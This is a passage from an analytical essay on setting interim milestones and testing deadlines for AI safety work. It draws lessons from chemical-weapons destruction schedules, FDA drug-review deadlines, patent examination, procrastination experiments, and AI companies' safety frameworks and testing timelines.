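Those two sites were Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky. The Army had planned to carry all the weapons to three large incinerators, but Congress banned moving them across state lines, so every site needed its own plant. Then people living nearby objected to incineration, and operators on Johnston Atoll did find small amounts of live agent coming out of the smokestack. Congress ordered a search for other methods, and the group conducting it met for more than five years. Pueblo and Blue Grass adopted neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with hot water and a caustic chemical. By December 2019, Pueblo had destroyed 42 percent of its stock and Blue Grass about 2.3 percent.

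Some of this delay was deliberate. An Army official told Congress in 1991 that, because safety came first, "schedule will not be a primary driver for this program", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022). A late finish can be better than a dangerous one, but the percentages still did not show how late the finish would be.

### Which states met their extended dates

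Accounts of the other states conflict. Walker writes that the smaller possessors had finished by 2009, or by 2015 in Syria's case, but his section on Libya gives 2014 as its completion date. The legal notes in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) and the completion dates in Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* resolve most of the conflict.

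| State | Deadline that applied | Finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 31 December 2008 | 10 July 2008 | Met |
| India | 28 April 2009 | 16 March 2009 | Met |
| Albania | 29 April 2007, with no extension | 11 July 2007 | Missed by ten weeks |
| Libya | 29 April 2012 | 2013 or 2014 | Missed |
| Russia | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 | Missed by more than five years |
| United States | 29 April 2012 | July 2023 | Missed by more than eleven years |

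Albania had only 16 tonnes to destroy, but the first barrel exploded in its new incinerator a few weeks before the deadline. Libya's earlier date probably covers the mustard agent it first declared, and its later date includes about 500 artillery shells that the Gaddafi government had hidden. Iraq and Syria joined the treaty later, under different arrangements.

Eurasia Review's *Russia Destroys 62% Of Its Chemical Weapons* reports that the members postponed the final deadline to December 2015. The OPCW's report mentions no such deadline. It says the three late states submitted plans with their own completion dates, so 2015 was a target Russia set for itself.

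Libya's figures also show how a percentage can fall without any work being undone. OPCW (2012) put the destroyed share of Libya's Category 1 weapons at 54 percent. The share later fell to 51 percent because Libya had declared more weapons, although the amount destroyed was still about 13.5 tonnes. A safety team that discovers new risks halfway through a programme will see the same effect. It should report the new risks separately, so that nobody has a reason to leave them off the list.

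### What tonnes allow that safety work does not

Chemical weapons are close to an ideal case for a numeric milestone. Each state had to declare its stock when it joined, although Albania, Libya and Syria did not declare everything at first. Progress was measured in tonnes, a unit that stayed the same from 1997 to 2012. Inspectors spent 7,202 working days at destruction plants in 2012 alone, 62 percent of the OPCW's inspection time. Safety programmes usually lack both a constant unit and outside inspectors. Even percentages that inspectors had verified could be off by a decade as a guide to when the United States would finish, so a count of completed safety tests deserves less trust as a forecast.

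Even here, the finish date depends on how "finished" is defined. Russia's 2017 date marks the end of the first stage, which destroyed the chemical agents but left tens of thousands of tonnes of toxic liquid. Some of that liquid still awaited treatment two years later.

### Five explanations for a late finish

The simplest explanation is that people do the easy items first. Russia's targets counted tonnes of chemical agent, whether the agent was in a tank or spread over thousands of shells. Its first two plants, at Gorny and Kambarka, handled blister agents stored in bulk. Together these sites held about 7,500 tonnes, or 19 percent of the national stock, so emptying them was almost enough to meet the 20 percent target. Two other sites, Shchuchye and Kizner, held nerve agents inside millions of shells and warheads, and Russia was still building the Kizner plant in 2012.

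Planners can also be too optimistic because they imagine how the work should go instead of checking how long similar work has taken, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In 1986, Congress told the Army to destroy the American stockpile by September 1994. Two years later it moved the date to April 1997, and by 1990 the Army expected to miss that too. But optimism alone would make early targets slip as well as late ones, and the United States met its first two under the treaty. Optimism also doesn't explain the 2012 deadline. The American ambassador, Eric Javits, requested that date because it was the latest the treaty allowed, and he said at the time that his country did not expect to meet it.

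Present bias is a tendency to give today's costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2008), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed how it can lead people to start a project and never finish it. Suppose a researcher counts anything in the future at 80 percent of its real size, and each week of delay loses her 3.5 points of benefit. The first stage of her project takes 4 points of effort. Postponing it for a week feels as bad as 0.8 × (4 + 3.5) = 6 points of effort now, so she does it today. The second stage takes 20 points. Postponing that feels like only 0.8 × (20 + 3.5) = 18.8 points, so she puts it off until next week. She means to do it then, but next week she makes the same calculation. If each stage had taken 12 points, postponing either one would have felt like 0.8 × (12 + 3.5) = 12.4 points, and she would have finished the project.

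Effort may also rise as a goal gets closer. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed this in the 1930s to explain why rats ran faster as they neared food. If teams behave the same way, they will speed up before each target and may slow down just after it. The speeding up is one possible cause of deadline bunching. But this effect should make the last stretch fast, so it cannot by itself explain a finish that drags on for years.

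The fifth explanation applies to projects that several partners share. Each partner may work harder early on so that the others see the project getting closer to completion and put in more effort themselves. Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, builds on a 2007 model of this by the economist Sebastian Kessing. In the model, *n* partners each receive a reward when their combined work reaches a fixed total, and each extra unit of effort at any moment is more tiring than the last. They discount future costs and rewards at a rate *r*. The most efficient plan has effort growing at rate *r*, because later effort weighs less. If the partners can always see the total, their effort grows more slowly, at a rate of

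*r* × *n* / (2*n* − 1)

Georgiadis calls this frontloading, meaning that partners do more of the work early than they would under the efficient plan. Effort still rises throughout the project. With two partners, a ten-year project and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the efficient plan puts 38 percent of the work in the first five years. Partners who watch each other do 42 percent in that time, which is less than half. The effect therefore cannot explain why a programme runs ahead of an even pace.

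In the same model, an interim check can lead the partners to put off work. If the two partners see the total only once before the end, after five years, and finish at the final deadline, they do just 23 percent of the work in the first half. A partner who skips work before the check has to make up only half of it afterwards, because the other partner does the rest. In this model it is better to hide progress until the deadline. But the model assumes that everyone knows exactly how much work the project needs. Safety teams don't know this, and finding out is one of the main reasons to check progress.

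A manager can often tell the explanations apart by recording hours as well as completed items.

| Explanation | Hours worked | Items finished per hour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items first | Steady | Falls over time | Weight items by difficulty |
| Optimistic planning | Steady | Below plan from the start | Base estimates on similar past work |
| Present bias | Fall when a costly stage comes up | Steady | Split the costly stage |
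| Effort rising near a goal | Rise before each target | Steady | Set smaller, more frequent targets |
| Partners drawing each other in | Depend on what partners can see | Steady | Measure each partner's work separately |

The American slowdown of 2012 fits the first two rows best. Output collapsed because the remaining sites had no working plants, and more effort at the other seven could not have changed that.

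### Forty tests, ten of them hard

Suppose a safety team of three people plans 40 tests of a new model. The plan allows 20 weeks, assuming an average of one and a half staff-weeks per test, and sets an interim target of finishing 75 percent of the tests by week 15. But 30 of the tests are easy and take one staff-week each, while a careful estimate would put the other ten at six staff-weeks each. An easy test might run a standard set of questions, while a hard one might require building a new simulated computer network and watching the model work in it for days.

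The team does the 30 easy tests first and finishes them in week 10, meeting the 75 percent target five weeks early. At three tests a week, the last ten would take less than four weeks, so the manager expects to finish in week 14. But those ten are the hard tests, and they need 60 staff-weeks, or 20 more weeks for three people. The team will finish in week 30, ten weeks late.

Suppose the whole team works on the first hard test together, and it takes nine staff-weeks instead of six. If the other hard tests take about as long, the outlook in week 13 is worse than it was in week 10, even though the team has completed another test.

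| Measure | Week 10 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finished | 75% | 78% |
| Work finished, weighted by difficulty | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Hard tests finished | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Estimated work remaining | 60 staff-weeks | 81 staff-weeks |
| Expected finish | Week 30 | Week 40 |

Each of the lower rows suggests a repair. If tests are weighted by difficulty, a test estimated at six staff-weeks counts six times as much as a test estimated at one. A team could abuse this by exaggerating the difficulty of tests it knows to be quick, so someone outside the team should approve the weights before work starts. The approved weights should then stay fixed for judging whether the team has met its target, while the team updates a separate set for forecasting.

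A second repair is to require hard items in every stage. The team could divide its work into four stages of ten tests each, with three hard tests in each of the first two stages and two in each of the last two. On the original estimates, the stages need 25, 25, 20 and 20 staff-weeks, so reasonable target dates are weeks 9, 17, 24 and 30. If the team starts with a hard test, it learns in week 3 instead of week 13 that its estimate was too low. Managers have ten more weeks to add people, shorten the list or move the date. The rule matters even more if a payment depends on each stage, since the team then has a financial reason to leave the hard tests until last.

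The third repair is to report the estimated work remaining, with a range, at every interim date. This is the only measure in the table that bears directly on when the team will finish. It relies on judgment, and a team under pressure may report too low a figure, but a reviewer can catch this by comparing successive reports. If three people work for five weeks and the estimate falls by five staff-weeks instead of 15, the finish date is slipping, even if the count is on target.

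For the same reason, anyone who sets interim targets should calculate the pace each step requires, as in the table for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the last step needs a faster pace than the team has ever reached on comparable work, the end date is probably wrong.

### When early effort is right

Doing easy items first can be sensible. Easy tests may find serious problems with little effort, and a developer can start repairing those while the hard tests continue. They can also speed up later work. If software from the 30 easy tests cut each hard test from six staff-weeks to four, it would save 20 staff-weeks. This gain would appear at once in the estimate of work remaining, but not in the count of finished tests.

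Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also gives a reason to do much of the safety research itself early. It treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger from every later AI system. The danger at any moment is the danger without protection multiplied by e^(−*S*), where *S* is the stock of knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* therefore halves the danger from the current AI system and all later ones.

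Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". In the main example, a company spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, so its AI systems do not advance. It then carries out the development it would otherwise have done, exactly a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much after a year. Development that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

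In this scenario, the policy reduces the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the model's central assumption. However, customers receive no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have had. If research is as productive as the central assumption, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning also leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

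Even in the model, a later start is sometimes better. More capable AI systems might make safety research more productive, and early findings might not apply to later systems. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause for safety research. If productivity triples over the 18 months of development, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best start moves to about month 2, with almost no gain. If both happen, the best start moves to month 9, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

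The percentages rest on forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent risk, the 18 months, and the estimate that safety measures could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derived the productivity of safety research, which has not yet been measured, from that last estimate. Other forecasters put the risk far lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the survey questions did not cover exactly the same event. The model also assumes that the company follows the policy and that the danger ends once development is complete. Different figures would change the best length for the learning period, but not the argument that lasting knowledge is worth having early.

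Gan's policy also differs from front-loading in the usual sense. In the main example, the company gains safety knowledge at an almost exactly even pace, with 41 percent of the eventual total coming in the first 12 of 30 months, or 40 percent of the time. The knowledge comes early only relative to the AI systems it has to protect, which have not advanced at all by then. An interim target based on this argument should therefore specify what a company must know before it trains a more capable model, since a calendar date alone would let development overtake the safety work.

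## Setting deadlines for testing without lowering its quality

Most testing milestones have a calendar date, and a team running late can often meet it by testing less. The closest comparison with a long record is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines are safe and effective enough to sell.

### Drug reviews under a clock

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency had to review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months. For drugs that promised a significant improvement, called priority applications, it had to review 90 percent within six months. In 1997, Congress began shortening the standard limit to ten months. If the FDA missed its goals, it risked losing the fees that paid for many of its reviewers.

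Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, point out that a drug still under review in month 13 could no longer help the FDA meet a 12-month goal. The agency therefore had much less reason to hurry with it. A target for the average review time would have given some credit for speeding up any review, however long it had already taken.

The fullest analysis of the results is by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They used records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, and they adjusted for the year, the size of the FDA's staff and the company that made the drug. The table gives the approval rate under each deadline as a multiple of the rate in the same month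 of review before there were deadlines. (The paper speaks only of a "baseline", but its before and after figures for priority drugs are reciprocals of each other, so they compare the same month in the two periods.)

| Deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority drugs, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard drugs, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
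| Standard drugs, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

This is deadline bunching, an unusual number of completions just before a due date. When Congress moved the standard deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved too, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the bunching. Approvals of priority drugs also rose about elevenfold in month 7 and tenfold in month 9. The drop after the ten-month deadline is less clear and could be due to chance.

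### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn first reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later than drugs it approved at any other time. About 14 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second either left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, on their labels.

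The FDA rejected the finding. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, said that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency also said that its approval dates differed from the study's and that it could not reproduce the results. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

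Carpenter admitted to some errors, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many warnings too. He published his data and a 151-page reply. The link between deadlines and safety problems was weaker after the correction but still present. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of severe problems in 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and in 5 percent of 226 others (11 or 12). The odds of a problem were roughly three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 8.

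It did not settle the argument over dates. In the corrected data, only 28 percent of the drugs count as near-deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted review time differently, for instance for drugs that went through more than one round of review. If most approvals did come at the deadline, the comparison group would be a small set of unusual drugs.

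The 2012 study followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 (247 in the analysis of safety alerts) and accounted for the disease, how many drugs already treated it, and the company's experience. The intervals below come from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
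| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of one form of the drug, such as a tablet | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first three results are in the same direction, but the intervals are too wide to plan around "seven times". The FDA also did not assign drugs to approval dates at random. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs and tried other time windows, and never found a significant result in the opposite direction, but some hidden difference between the groups could still explain part of the gap.

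They suspect the damage happened in the last stage of the review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about risks and safe use. After the deadlines came in, the agency was also less likely to consult its outside advisory committees before approving a drug. It may have consulted them least for approvals near the deadline, but that result was significant in only one of two models. In AI testing, the last stage is when people read the transcripts, argue about odd results and write the conclusion.

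### How a sharp deadline can do more harm than a gradual one

An example shows why the cases that finish exactly on time may be the ones to worry about. Suppose ten AI models need 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 weeks of testing, and the deadline is week 6. Cutting the last week of needed testing lowers safety by 1 point, cutting the week before that lowers it by 2 more, then 3, and so on, because testers drop the least useful work first. A team that misses the deadline loses 12 points, however late it is.

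If a model needs 10 weeks of testing, stopping at week 6 loses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points. That is less than the penalty for being late, so the team stops. If the model needs 11 weeks, stopping at week 6 would lose 15 points, so the team accepts the penalty and, since it is late anyway, tests for the full time. The last column shows what happens if the team instead loses 2.5 points for each week it is late.

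| Weeks needed | Finish with one fixed penalty | Finish with a charge per week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | On time, with all the testing | On time, with all the testing |
| 7 | Week 6 | Week 6 |
| 8 | Week 6 | Week 6 |
| 9 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
| 10 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
| 11 | Week 11 | Week 9 |
| 12 | Week 12 | Week 10 |

With the fixed penalty, five of the ten models finish in week 6, and four of those get too little testing. The models that finish late get all the testing they need. The drug studies show the same pattern, since drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than the rest. With the weekly charge, no model loses more than two weeks of testing, and the total safety loss falls from 20 points to 16.

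The advantage depends on the numbers, which are invented. A high weekly charge would cause as much rushing as a high fixed penalty. But a manager reviewing a testing programme's records should check most carefully the evaluations that finished in the last few days before the deadline, even though they all met it.

### Patent examiners and the hours they get

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough for legal protection. At the US Patent Office, they work to quotas that rise with seniority. Each promotion typically cuts the time allowed for a comparable application by about a tenth, and the allowance falls by nearly half between a junior and a senior grade. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* With less time, the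 examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

This design answers an objection to the drug studies, because it compares each examiner with the same person a few years earlier. Promotion also changes other things, such as experience and supervision. But experience should make an examiner better at finding reasons to refuse, so it is unlikely to explain weaker searches.

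The same two researchers studied end-of-period work in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020). Examiners completed nearly half of their first reports just before a deadline. The office let examiners start working from home in stages, and the share of last-minute reports jumped as soon as they did. The main harm was delay, because rushed first reports needed correcting in later rounds. Frakes and Wasserman attributed about a sixth of the yearly growth in the office's backlog to procrastination.

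### What carries over to AI evaluation

As with FDA reviews, everyone can see when an AI evaluation report is late, but a weak report may do no visible harm for years. Testers in all three fields can also save time by searching less, and readers of the final report may not notice.

The FDA's experience may understate the problem for AI companies. The agency received more staff along with its deadlines, and it did not profit from the drugs it approved. An AI company that tests its own model loses sales while testing delays the release. Patent examiners can also correct a rushed first report in the next round. An AI company can sometimes fix a released model, but not after publishing its weights, since anyone may have copied them.

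Other differences make the sizes of these effects a poor guide to AI testing. A drug stays the same during its review, but developers often change a model while others are testing it. Drug reviewers mostly check trials that someone else ran, while AI evaluators have to run the tests themselves. Nobody can yet repeat Carpenter's analysis for AI, because no one has the start dates, finish dates and later failures for hundreds of AI evaluations. Companies could make it possible in a few years by publishing those dates.

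### Experiments with evenly spaced deadlines

If one final deadline causes a rush, several smaller ones might prevent it. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested this in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In their first study, 99 working professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own and could have put all three on the last day. Each day of lateness took 1 percent off the grade in both classes. The class with imposed deadlines averaged about 89 out of 100 and the other about 86.

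That comparison used two existing classes, which may have differed already. The second study was a proper experiment in which 60 people proofread three texts in three weeks. Each text contained 100 planted errors. The readers earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late.

| Deadlines | Errors found, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One a week, set by the experimenters | About 136 |
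| Chosen by the reader | About 104 |
| One for everything, at the end | About 70 |

Later field experiments were less encouraging. In *Field and Online Experiments on Self-Control*, Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Students with weekly requirements were less likely to complete the hours than students who could spread them as they liked. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020), found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not help them finish more tasks. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Stephen Knowles and colleagues (2022) invited people to fill in a survey that earned money for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The fewest people responded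 when they had a month, and the most when they had no deadline.

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. People proofread worse when they are tired and do it all in one night, so spreading the work out improves it. Quality can vary less when people study for a fixed number of hours or fill in a survey, and the only question is whether they finish.

The penalties differed too. The proofreaders lost a dollar for each day a text was late, and could still earn money from it. Where missing one weekly requirement puts the whole reward at risk, each extra deadline adds another way to fail, and a student with one bad week may give up. In the survey, the only penalty for delay was losing the chance to respond, and people given a month seem to have concluded that there was no hurry.

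All this evidence comes from individuals, most of them students, doing tasks that took hours or weeks. The proofreading experiment had only about 20 people in each group. The safest inference for a team that tests AI models is that evenly spaced deadlines are worth trying for work that suffers when rushed, as long as missing one has only minor consequences and does not cancel the rest.

### The Seoul deadline

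AI governance has had one deadline that applied to many companies at once. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. They had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

| Company | First published framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge |
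| Naver | Summer 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Not on METR's list after the summit |

The last row relies on the list of published policies that the evaluator METR compiled in early 2025. A company could be missing from the list because METR did not count what the company had published as a framework of this kind.

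Three of the ten companies on METR's list had a framework before they made the pledge. Of the other seven, one published within a few months and six waited until the month of the deadline. Some of those six would probably have published later or not at all without the deadline, so it prompted most of the companies that still lacked a framework to publish one. It had little visible effect on the six companies that METR did not list, and the pledge carried no penalty.

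The deadline also could not guarantee that a document was ready. xAI's draft said that it applied only to future systems the company was not yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025, but published it on 20 August. A tracker that recorded only whether each company had published something by February would have scored xAI the same as a company with a policy already in force.

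### Anthropic's three-month testing interval

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods.

In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It said it had used those days to improve the evaluations and that the delay had posed minimal risk. It also admitted that standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance out of the models in some tests. At the same time, it lengthened the testing interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

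Three days is a small overrun, and a team is right to miss a date if it uses the time to improve its tests. Anthropic's reason also fits the evidence from drugs and patents. But doubling the interval adds risk, because a model that becomes dangerous just after one test may go another six months before the next. The fourfold trigger limits this risk only if capability grows with effective compute. Better tools or prompts can make the same model more capable without setting off the trigger.

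Anthropic could have kept the three-month date and allowed a short extension for a stated reason. Instead, it permanently changed the rule, so the next team would have six months even when three were enough.

### Short testing times at OpenAI

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week that spring to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff reportedly received invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

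The following April, Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI Slashes AI Model Safety Testing Time* that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

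Both accounts can be true, since automation speeds up running tests more than reviewing them. But running the first day's tests faster will not reveal within a week a problem that takes two months of probing to find. The critics were mostly anonymous, and OpenAI has not published how long it tested each model internally, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

Outside testers of later models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, have still had three weeks or less. OpenAI paused some frontier training for safety reasons in August 2026, which showed that it will sometimes accept a delay. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, set no minimum number of days for testing.

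### Maximum and minimum times

The FDA's deadlines set a maximum time for a review, and so does the American executive order that asks developers for up to 30 days of government access before a release. A maximum protects the people waiting for a decision, but it also puts pressure on the tester, who can meet the deadline by doing less work.

If a minimum testing time prevents a company from releasing a model until 30 days after testers receive it, nobody gains by finishing on day 10, and a manager has no reason to ask for a quicker report. But a minimum does not make anyone use the time well, since a team could test for a week and leave the model idle for the rest of the time.

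Anthropic adopted a different kind of minimum on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that aims to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the original statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the minimum as one of several first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

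Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that his proposal would let a qualified agency extend the legal wait.

How much a wait slows the loop depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If a new frontier model arrived every 48 days, a 14-day wait would take up 29 percent of each model's time as the newest available for research. A 60-day wait would take up all of it, because the next model would arrive before the wait ended. This is only a rough guide, because training ends some time before release and researchers can keep using the previous model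 during the wait.

Fourteen days is also little time to learn about a model. A large company can assign many people to testing, but problems that emerge only with long use will not show up in two weeks.

Checking is another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Amodei does not say who will check the 14 days or publish a log of the work done with the new model. It also notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The second point is more serious because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. An independent evaluator could at least check the dates and a sample of the work. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR may already have the access it needs.

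Anthropic's delay to its next model also has a minimum length. The company moved the start of training from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic has not said what result would satisfy it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date, although Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

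Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause depends on a condition instead of a number of days. A condition avoids the rush to meet a date, but without a written test of whether it has been met, the company can end the pause whenever it likes.

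### Dates, triggers and extensions

A calendar date is easy to check and takes no account of how fast models are improving. A trigger, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, follows the models more closely. The time between such triggers is

12 × ln 4 / ln *g* months

where *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. If it grows tenfold, the trigger comes every 7.2 months, and a six-month date would come first. If it grows a hundredfold, the trigger comes every 3.6 months and the date hardly matters. A team that cannot predict *g* should use both and test at whichever comes first.

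A jump in capability would be a better trigger than compute, since capability is what testers care about, but someone has to test the model to notice the jump. A team can run a short set of tests every week or two and begin a full evaluation when the score rises by a stated amount. These tests have to be hard enough that current models fail many of them, and the team should also set a date for a full evaluation in case the short tests miss a jump.

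The minimum testing period should start when testers have working access to the version the developer plans to release. Otherwise the developer can use up the period with early checkpoints or technical delays. Testers should spend part of the period, perhaps the last quarter, reading and debating the results without running new tests, because the FDA's reviewers seem to have rushed that stage.

Some evaluations will still need more time, and the team should write the rule for extensions before it knows which ones. A manager who decides during launch week knows that an extension will delay the launch, but not whether it will prevent any harm. The FDA, for example, may add three months to a review deadline if a company submits major new information late in the review. Because the reason and the length are fixed in advance, nobody has to admit failure to get an extension.

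A similar rule for a 30-day minimum might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Effect on the testing period |
|---|---|
| Testers get working access to the release version | Day 1 |
| The developer changes the model in a way that could affect a result | The affected domains start again |
| Access or computers fail | Add the days lost |
| Testers find a serious problem that they cannot explain | Add 14 days |
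| Testers finish early | None; the release waits until day 30 |
| The company has announced a launch date | None; the launch moves |

Someone who is not responsible for the product's sales should decide whether an event has occurred. The company should also publish every extension and the reason for it. If most evaluations need an extension, 30 days is too short and the team should lengthen the standard period. If no evaluation gets one, either the period is generous or testers have learned not to ask for more time.

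## Deciding what follows from a hit or a miss

When a team misses a milestone, its organisation can block a release, withhold or redirect money, report the miss publicly, or do nothing. As with extensions, it should choose before the work starts, while nobody knows whom the choice will hurt.

Blocking the release of a model that fails its test protects the public even if it motivates nobody, whereas the other consequences work only by changing how people behave. But blocking releases also gives the whole company a reason to want an easy test.

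Withholding money after a missed milestone penalises the team, but it can also make the original problem worse, because a safety team that loses its budget will do less safety work while the risk remains. A funder can limit the damage by moving the money to another team with the same aim, if there is one.

Public reporting is a mild enough consequence to use for goals that have a real chance of being missed. It works only if the organisation cares what some of the report's readers think, such as regulators, customers or its own staff. A target with no consequence can still help a team plan, and it gives nobody a reason to disguise the result.

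If managers set a harder target every time a team hits one early, the team learns to hold back its results. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### When only the team can see its progress

Funders of research often have to take a team's word for how much progress it has made. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, the economists Green and Taylor (2016) cite a survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. Green and Taylor ask whether a funder can still use reports it cannot verify.

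In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The first has no value by itself, and only the team knows when it happens. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project. While the team works, breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate. None arrive while the team secretly diverts the funder's money, for example to a pet project. The funder can stop paying but cannot fine the team.

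Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project costs £1 million every six months and is worth £6 million when complete. Each breakthrough takes six months of honest work on average, and the team gains 50 pence from every pound it diverts.

A single final deadline works badly. With one month left, a team that still needs both breakthroughs has about a 1.2 percent chance of finishing, which falls to about 0.3 percent with half a month left. Halving the time halves the money the team can divert but cuts its chance of success by about three quarters, so at some point it gives up and diverts what remains.

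The funder could instead end the project if the team has made no breakthrough by an earlier date. But since the funder can't check, every team would claim to have made one. Paying teams to admit failure would keep them honest, but it would also end projects that might have succeeded. Green and Taylor show that the best contract for the funder works as follows, with the numbers from the example:

1. The funder guarantees money for 11.4 months and asks for no reports. This date is the soft deadline.
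2. If the project is still unfinished, the funder asks whether the team has made the first breakthrough. A team that says yes gets 8.8 more months to finish. This is a hard deadline.
3. A team that says no goes on probation. The funder keeps paying but cancels the project at random, with a chance of about 11 percent each month. If the team reports a breakthrough before that happens, it gets the same 8.8 months to finish.
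4. The team receives a reward only if it completes the project.

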